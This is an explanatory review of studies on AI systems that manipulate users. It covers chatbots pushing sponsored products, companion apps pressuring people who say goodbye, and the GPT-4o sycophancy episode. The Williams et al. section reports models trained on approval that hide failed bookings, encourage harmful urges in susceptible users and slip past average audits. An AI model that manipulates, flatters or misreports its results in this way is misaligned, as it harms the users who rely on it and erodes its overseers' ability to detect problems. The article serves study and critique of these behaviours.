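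But keeping the book doesn't show that the buyer would have chosen it after a fair comparison. The chatbot prevented one by talking down the alternatives for reasons unrelated to what the buyer wanted to read. This is process harm to the buyer, and the writers of the other books lose out too.

The 5-point fall is a poor measure of this harm because it was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. There was also a smaller but still significant fall among those who had read only neutral descriptions. Some of the fall may reflect people's annoyance at learning that they had been in a study of manipulation.

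The experiment shows widespread process harm but very little outcome harm. The random choice of sponsored books explains much of the low outcome harm. In practice, a company may pay to promote a product because it has a high profit margin or because it wouldn't sell on its merits. A bad choice also matters more with a loan or a medicine than with a $7 novel.

### An assistant that is always wrong

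Shoppers might learn to distrust a chatbot after enough bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people learn this from repeated conversations. Its third experiment is the most informative because it randomly varied whether participants found out the right answers.

University students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. About 200 of them then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. In the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer, on a question the student had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how many students gave up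 their correct answer.

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the correct answer after each chat | 67% | 21% |
| Never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to discount the bad assistant, but the others did not. The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be due to chance, so four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on how much those students trusted the fifth. In an earlier experiment, Jones and colleagues used the questions students felt least sure about. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded students 89% of the time, and the always-right one 90%.

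The students could recognize some bad arguments. In the first four conversations without feedback, when the assistant disagreed with them, it convinced them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But the false claims they resisted apparently didn't make them trust it less later.

Feedback was also of limited use for detecting manipulation. In the first experiment, students who had seen the always-wrong assistant fail could tell that it was unreliable, but they thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

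People were also persuaded when they knew the adviser was a machine. In the fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, GPT-5 got people to agree 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers, even though 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged it to be an AI.

These success rates are higher than in most persuasion experiments, probably because the questions were puzzles with low stakes. They are not estimates of how often a chatbot could talk someone out of a political opinion. The lesson about feedback probably applies to shopping, though. A customer soon discovers that headphones are broken, but someone who quite enjoys a sponsored novel will never learn whether they would have liked the other four better.

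### Warnings during the conversation

If experience doesn't teach people to notice steering, software might point it out as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does this and tested it on 488 American adults. Each participant picked a question and discussed it with a chatbot that had a harmful hidden goal, adapted from the one in Shen and colleagues' experiment. For example, it nudged people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

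For 238 of the participants, DISARM switched on after the chatbot's third reply. A notice in the middle of the screen warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and identified the pressure in its latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a manipulative tactic. When participants clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might influence them and identified the hidden incentive behind it. Participants could also open a summary of the conversation, laid out like a nutrition label.

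The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without DISARM. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 3.3 points for those who had DISARM. Smith and colleagues report this 12-point difference as 78% less belief change. DISARM users also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, while the other group rated them 5.0.

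Awareness didn't make most people confrontational. Of the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent, about 40% showed no resistance, 28% argued with the substance of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

DISARM may have worked better than the "Sponsored" labels because it pointed to the exact words and explained their purpose. It also gave people a much better reason to resist, since people have grounds to doubt financial advice if they learn the chatbot is steering them toward big risks, but a sponsor is little reason to doubt a novel. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it tested all of DISARM's features together.

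Nobody used DISARM with an honest chatbot, so it's unclear how much of the effect was good judgement and how much was distrust of all advice, good or bad. Some participants may also have reported less change in their beliefs because the screen had just told them they were being manipulated and they didn't want to look gullible.

The bigger obstacle is that DISARM needs the chatbot's plans, which a shop won't hand over. The researchers had made their chatbot plan its tactic and incentive before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that plan rather than finding the manipulation by reading the conversation.

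Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11. DISARM therefore shows what accurate warnings might achieve, but its creators don't yet have a way to produce those warnings for an ordinary chatbot.

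### Advertising in chatbots today

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a "last resort", according to Salvi and colleagues. By the end of August, the advertising business was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and it covered 89 countries, although The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 83.

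The company's central promise is that advertising doesn't affect what ChatGPT tells people. "We will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you," Altman wrote, as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. The rules for the test are in OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of a page on testing ads:

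- Ads carry a "sponsored" label and appear separately from the answer.
- OpenAI chooses them by matching advertisers to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before.
- Advertisers see totals, such as the number of clicks, but not conversations.
- Ads don't appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics.
- Only adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see ads, and OpenAI withholds them from anyone who says they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be.

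EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes separate systems for writing replies and selecting ads, which is consistent with the promise, although the ad system also uses a language model to interpret the conversation.

If OpenAI keeps to this, ChatGPT's ads won't come with instructions for the chatbot to persuade, the factor that mattered most in the book experiment. They are closest to the placement version, which had little effect. But users would have trouble telling if ChatGPT were later instructed to persuade them. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had made no difference to its measures of consumer trust. That's reassuring about labelled ads next to an answer, but those measures would be unlikely to reveal bias inside the answer, since people don't lose trust over steering they haven't noticed. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent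 audits of system prompts and model behaviour, which would check the promise more directly.

Google seems to be heading the same way. It has already tested ads in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine. In *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, Horne (2026) describes a vacancy at Google DeepMind for a senior engineer who would lead work on advertising in Gemini, including ways to pick relevant ads based on several messages in a conversation. In *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, Dergarabedian (2026) attributes the plan to slowing growth in Google's advertising business.

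OpenAI's promise covers only ChatGPT's answers. Amazon, eBay and Walmart have their own AI shopping tools, and a retailer can decide what its assistant recommends. Salvi and colleagues didn't examine the instructions behind those tools, so their experiment shows what such an assistant could do if a retailer told it to push certain products, but not that any retailer has done so.

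## Companion apps that respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure

Companion apps make money when people keep coming back to talk. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tried out five popular companion apps and found that all of them sold subscriptions and an in-app currency. One, HiWaifu, played a full-screen video ad whenever the user opened a chat. Some apps also limit free messages. A 23-year-old woman told Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, that her AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and that winning him back used up her daily allowance of messages, so she had to pay for more.

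At least one company, Chai Research, has published its method for making conversations longer. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company, which runs the companion app Chai, trained a second model on data from users' conversations to filter out less engaging replies, much as Hackenburg and colleagues used one to pick the most persuasive replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made the average conversation up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%.

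A company with this motive has a lot to gain from keeping users who are about to leave, and users often announce that they are leaving. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School studied these goodbyes in 2025 with Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp. According to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), they found that between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set. On some apps, more than half did so after longer conversations. Saying goodbye before closing the app gives the chatbot a chance to reply, and the user may feel rude leaving that reply unanswered.

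### Six tactics in 1,200 farewells

De Freitas's team audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. A GPT model played the user in every conversation. It exchanged four rounds of small talk with the chatbot, then the researchers sent an ordinary goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times on each app, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers then classified the chatbots' replies, with very high agreement on every app, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The Harvard Gazette quotes most of the examples below.

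| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Claims that leaving hurts it | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Questions the user about leaving | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at a reward for staying | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
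| Restraint | Writes as if the user can't go without permission | Describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | Asks another question about the user's day | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies to a goodbye were manipulative, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for these five apps. Flourish, which is designed for mental health and wellness, produced no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

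Flourish shows that a chatbot can be friendly and still let people leave without pressuring them to stay. It doesn't show which design decision made the difference, because a wellness app may use a different model and different instructions, and its characters serve a different purpose. Rates also varied among the other five apps. Chai's was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's, although both apps offer characters to chat with for fun. Companies that run companion apps evidently have a good deal of control over how their chatbots respond to a goodbye.

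### How long people stayed

The researchers tested whether five of these tactics work on American adults, leaving out one rare tactic, ignoring the goodbye. The abstract gives a total of 3,300 participants, but the samples for the three experiments add up to 3,458.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person then sent Jessie one of three prewritten farewells, and Jessie replied with a randomly chosen response, either a polite goodbye or one of the five tactics. A prominent button for ending the conversation then appeared. Participants could press it immediately or chat for up to ten more minutes, and they didn't know that the researchers would pay them for the extra time.

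In another experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange in which a user said goodbye and a chatbot from a fictional company replied. They then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The table shows the results of both experiments. A dagger marks a rating significantly higher than the rating for a neutral goodbye.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Would quit the app (0–100) | Would criticise it (0–100) |
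|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74† | 67† |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60† | 52† |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70† | 62† |

All five tactics kept people in the chat significantly longer than the polite goodbye did. The most effective was fear of missing out, for which Jessie wrote, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The researchers report that it increased messages sent after the goodbye by up to 14 times, from an average of 0.23 to 3.60. The multiple is so large mainly because almost everyone who got a polite goodbye left without another word. The tactic added between three and four short messages, about 17 words in all, and 82 seconds.

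Part of even this effect may have little to do with manipulation, since people ordinarily answer when someone speaks to them. All five manipulative replies reopen the conversation, while "Goodbye and take care" closes it. The researchers didn't test an innocent reply that also invites an answer, such as asking what time the user's exam starts tomorrow, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the manipulation itself.

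Many participants showed that habit. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it. One participant, whom Jessie had begged not to go, reassured her that she had "been more than enough." Another responded to the grab on the arm by offering to come back after 8 p.m. These people knew they were talking to software. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, an interview with Karpas (2026), Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that knowing this doesn't stop people from reacting socially.

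### Curiosity and anger

People might also have stayed because they were enjoying themselves. To check, the researchers asked participants how they had felt right after Jessie's reply, and tested statistically whether those feelings explained the extra engagement.

Enjoyment explained none of the effect. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" message. In every conversation the researchers read that continued after that message, the user had shown curiosity, often by asking what the thing was. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, probably because angry people sent a quick retort and left. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" Guilt explained nothing, even when Jessie claimed to exist only for the user, though few people are likely to feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago.

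The researchers didn't assign the feelings at random, so these explanations are less certain than the finding that the tactics kept people talking. The conclusion that enjoyment didn't keep them talking is better supported, because it also held up in a third experiment. In that experiment, 1,160 people chatted for 5 or 15 minutes and then got either a neutral goodbye or the "one more thing" message. The message raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and barely changed enjoyment.

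Appealing to fear of missing out worked equally well after the short chat and the long one, so a company doesn't need to build a relationship before using this tactic. But the experiment doesn't show whether a relationship would make guilt more effective, because it tested only fear of missing out, and 15 minutes is short compared with the months some people spend with a companion.

### The tactics people resented and the one they didn't

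Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect did the most damage to the fictional company. People who read them were far more likely to want to quit the app and to criticise it, and also more inclined to think the company should be liable for harm. Replies that appealed to fear of missing out caused no detectable damage on any of these measures. De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" such manipulation, and that the tactics people don't notice may be the most harmful.

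His own data suggest something slightly different, because readers rated all five tactics, including fear of missing out, as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. They noticed something but apparently didn't think it was bad enough to hold against the company. They were also reading someone else's conversation, where a tactic is easier to spot than it is when you want to know what the "one more thing" is. Noticing does seem to help. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the study, adds that curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceived a manipulative intent.

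De Freitas and his colleagues describe a conflict between short-term use and a company's reputation. The conflict is real for restraint and neglect, assuming that people act on what they say in a survey. A company that used these tactics to gain a few more minutes of chat could lose customers. There is hardly any conflict for fear of missing out, which kept people longest and did the company no harm. Market pressure would then push companies to drop restraint and neglect but keep using fear of missing out. De Freitas partly concedes this in the Harvard Gazette, where he advises companies to reconsider these tactics or at least to use only some of them.

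### Whether the companies meant it

The audit recorded what the chatbots wrote but not why they wrote it. The researchers leave open whether the behaviour came from developers' instructions, training for engagement or a side effect of training, and whether the designers knew about it.

How often the apps used each tactic is some evidence that the tactics weren't carefully planned. If the companies had tuned their farewells to keep people talking, fear of missing out should have been the most common tactic, but it came fourth. Emotional neglect came second, though it was the least effective in the experiment and among the most resented. This isn't conclusive, because such pleading may work much better on devoted users than it did on strangers.

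Chai is the only one of the five companies known from its own paper to have selected replies for engagement, yet its app had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes. This also suggests that selecting for long conversations doesn't inevitably lead to such goodbyes, although the app may have changed between that paper and the audit.

Fiction is another likely source of this behavior. The text that language models learn from includes stories in which lovers beg and seize each other by the wrist. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters that appeared on the screen. Some users like possessive characters, and Linky, one of the apps that Rauh and colleagues tested, has a category for obsessive and sometimes violent partners. A user who picks such a character has, in a sense, asked for an emotional reaction to a goodbye. Training on users' ratings could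 strengthen the tendency if people rate emotional replies highly.

Some of the replies may also have been typical of how the chatbots talk throughout a conversation. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found that Replika expressed curiosity more often than any other emotion in simulated conversations. Participants in Chen and Hiniker's study described companions that ended every turn with a question. A chatbot that always asks a question will also ask one after a goodbye, and "Why? Are you going somewhere?" would then count as pressure to respond. De Freitas's team didn't measure how often the chatbots used similar language mid-conversation.

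According to Rauh and colleagues, a dark pattern can be unintentional, and El-Sayed and colleagues say the same of manipulative output. Intention still matters for deciding whom to blame, which becomes easier once a company has read an audit like this one and left its chatbot unchanged.

### Evidence since the audit

In an independent test in November 2025, Rauh and colleagues told the chatbots on their five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most of the chatbots expressed sadness or asked them to defend the decision. The result can't be compared with the earlier audit's 37%, because deleting an app is a bigger step than logging off for the evening and a handful of messages is too few to estimate a rate. But the test does show that chatbots were still replying this way, including on apps De Freitas's team never examined, since only Replika was in both studies.

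Chen and Hiniker provide evidence from real relationships, which the experiments lack. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman said her farewell conversation on Replika had made her "second-guess everything" about deleting the app. Another tried to break up with a possessive Character.AI companion, which replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her enough to put her off AI relationships. A third was visiting her boyfriend's city when she got notifications asking why she was with a person instead of her companion.

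The study can't show how common this is. It had sixteen volunteers, and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their relationships online. But the volunteers' accounts suggest that guilt and fear can work on people who are attached to a companion, even though guilt had no measurable role in the experiment with Jessie.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, suggests that people become attached to a companion because it comforts them, and that when it acts distressed, it also triggers their urge to look after it. Leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. He predicts that pleading will hold people longer the more attached they are. This has not yet been tested, but an experiment could let people bond with a chatbot over several weeks before it pleads with them.

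### What this leaves unknown about minors

All the participants in the three experiments were adults, and their average age was over 40. Chen and Hiniker's participants were young adults. De Freitas suggests that adolescents may be especially vulnerable because their social sensitivity develops faster than their impulse control. He infers this from developmental psychology, and he and his colleagues have not measured how adolescents respond when a chatbot pressures them to stay.

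The effect on minors could differ from the effect on adults at each step. These studies did not measure how often minors say goodbye to a chatbot, and a child who closes the app without doing so never sees the reply. A child who does see it may be more curious about the promised selfie, or less practised at ending a conversation politely. Staying may also be more harmful for minors, because a teenager saying goodnight to a companion at midnight on a school night is losing sleep, while an adult in a paid study lost only a minute or two.

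## Training a chatbot on user approval

De Freitas's team couldn't tell whether instructions or training caused companion apps to pressure users to stay when they said goodbye. Training alone can cause this behavior if people reward manipulative replies.

### How ratings change a model

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model first learns to imitate good answers and then goes through reinforcement learning. It writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

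People can't score every response, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a person would give. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal of training as an expected reward. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y)]

where x is the user's message, y is the reply, r is the predicted rating, and E is the average over all the replies the model might write. The user's actual interest, which we could call u(x, y), appears nowhere in the formula. This does no harm as long as r and u rank replies in the same order.

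Suppose a user describes a plan to quit a steady job and sell candles. An honest reply, which points out that the plan doesn't work financially, would please 60% of users, and a flattering one would please 80%. If the model flatters 20% of the time before training, its average approval is 64%, and it can reach 80% only by flattering every user.

How far the model moves depends on the strength of training, which Shapira and colleagues call β. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward, and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the candle example, the model would flatter 40% of the time at β = 5 and 65% of the time at β = 10.

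Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a model agree more with false beliefs exactly when the extra weight it gives to highly rated replies is greater, on average, for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. With light training, this means that agreement has the higher average rating. With heavy training, a few flattering replies with extremely high ratings can increase agreement even if honest replies are rated higher on average. Training has little to amplify if the original model gives nearly the same answer whatever the user believes. The researchers also tested reward models and found that ratings favoured agreement on 30% to 40% of prompts.

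### The simulated users of 2024

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how training a model for user approval changes its behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the cycle several times.

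| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage the urge and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user tried it and enjoyed it at first | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
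| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles. At first, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people would value a hard truth. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, describing some as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else sound advice. It distinguished between them using clues in each user's background, and the result held even when the background didn't mention gullibility.

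One safeguard, adding standard safety examples to the training data, did little even when they made up 75% of the data. Another, using a separate model to remove harmful conversations before training, often helped but backfired in the booking experiment. The chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings and instead asked users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which is harder to catch.

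These experiments are old, and the models were tiny by current standards, although a larger one with 27 billion parameters behaved the same way. The researchers also chose settings in which harmful behavior would earn high ratings. Their results show how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how often real people give them.

### Why an average audit looks clean

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are susceptible to manipulation, that 90% of its replies to them are manipulative, and that it never manipulates anyone else. If everyone receives the same number of replies, the manipulative share of all replies is 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%. An auditor who reads 100 replies at random would expect to find about two manipulative ones and has a 16% chance of finding none. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 2% of them would have been 10 million people.

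Standard tests can be even worse at detecting this behaviour, because their prompts may contain none of the clues that trigger it. When Williams and colleagues tested the therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no differently from the original model. Auditing only conversations with susceptible users would expose the problem, but the auditor would first have to identify those users.

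Children could be one such group, although Williams and colleagues didn't test this. Children's messages often reveal their age, for example by mentioning homework or a teacher. If children approve of flattery more readily than adults do, training on their ratings could produce a model that flatters children more.

### Training on real users

Meta later tried this kind of training on its own users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot using scores for helpfulness and safety, and gave the heart prediction no weight in one version, a small weight in another and a larger weight in the third. Each version answered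 at least a million real prompts.

The small weight increased the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and the larger one by 28%. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1 heart per 1,000 replies to 1.28. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

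The chatbot also learned to say "bye" more often. People tend to leave a heart as they sign off, so replies containing the word were twice as likely as average to get one. In the version with the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

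According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT began praising almost any idea and supporting delusions. OpenAI acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

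The trial was badly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same signal that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that had learned to please users would score well on those ratings.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough evidence of the problem to change the system prompt. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

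All of this is OpenAI's own account, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up ratings.

### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models approved of users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

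Three experiments with 2,405 American adults then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the sycophantic AI than with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

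| Experiment | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who got the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic one. Neither a warm style nor a label identifying the reply as AI-written significantly changed people's judgement. Participants were about 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot for similar advice, and some called it "objective" or "fair". They also rated its replies as higher in quality, so a model trained on ratings like these would learn to flatter.

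Everyone in these experiments received either endorsement or criticism, so the results don't show whether people who consult a chatbot end up worse than those who think the matter over alone. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group that had no chatbot. Its 1,500 participants stated which way they were leaning before making choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Even so, the chat brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to drive those choices further apart.

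Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of this benefit, but people's choices still ended up no further apart than without a chatbot. Participants also liked the more sycophantic version less. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results, since people may prefer some flattery to criticism but find too much of it tiresome.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 616 British adults, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. The chatbot was sycophantic in nearly every conversation. This affected how people felt about the conversation but wasn't associated with changes of opinion.

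The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement. A chatbot that discusses investments can supply useful facts along with its flattery. When a user asks about a quarrel with a friend, the chatbot has only the user's account, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Their participants had an average age of 38, so it is an inference that teenagers would react the same way. Teenagers' reactions matter because quarrels are common at that age and some teenagers take them to a chatbot.

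### Delusional spiralling

Some people become dangerously certain of something false after long conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. One support group has documented almost 300 such cases. The paper tests whether a person has to reason badly for this to happen by simulating a user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires (an "ideal Bayesian").

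Each round of the simulated conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The surer she is of an answer, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot receives two facts. Vaccines are safe in this example, and each fact has a 60% chance of pointing that way and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it makes whichever claim best supports the user's stated opinion, true or not. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random.
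4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

At first, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each claim that vaccines are safe multiplies her odds that they are safe by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each claim that they are dangerous divides those odds by 1.5. If she starts undecided, she becomes 99% sure of the false answer once claims of danger outnumber claims of safety by 12, because 1.5¹² is about 130. A few early doubts can lead her to the false answer, because the chatbot supports the doubts she voices, which makes her more likely to voice them again.

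The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π. The user almost never became 99% sure of the false answer with an impartial chatbot, but did so half the time with one that always flattered her. Even π = 0.1 produced significantly more spirals than impartiality. An earlier study estimated π at 50% to 70% for leading models.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the number of spirals but didn't end them, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to share and the user took them for a fair sample. If each of two facts has a 40% chance of pointing towards danger, a chatbot that picks facts to please a doubtful user can give her a true reason for doubt 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for an impartial one.

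Warning users also helped. Warned users try to work out how sycophantic the chatbot is while they consider the question itself. They spiralled far less often, but still more often than users of an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery became obvious enough for them to discount it. Warned users did worse against a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than against one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to spot.

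The simulation shows that users can spiral without being stupid or ill. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Chandra and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves and gave the user no doctor, friend or newspaper to check with. In Conlon and Schwardmann's more hopeful model, people who are used to flattery discount it correctly, and it misleads only those who don't expect it. In their experiment, the chatbot made people's choices more similar, especially among those who used AI at least weekly.

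Both models suggest that a child who thinks a chatbot is a neutral judge is at greater risk, although this too is an inference. The closest evidence that Chandra and colleagues cite is that adolescent friends who keep validating each other's negative thoughts become more anxious and depressed.

### How sycophantic current models are

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models in 500 conversations each. A simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages, for example by repeating a request or mentioning their own experience. The share of conversations with sycophantic replies ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

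These figures overstate how often an ordinary user would encounter sycophancy. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and kept the one that another model had failed, and they counted a conversation as a failure if it contained even one overgenerous clause.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) uses a narrower measure, how often a model reverses its stance. Across 17 mostly older models, the rate ranged from 5.3% for Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B. Google's small, fast models therefore did best in this test and worst in the other. The two tests used different versions, but the gap is still a good reason to state what a test counted when quoting its sycophancy rate.

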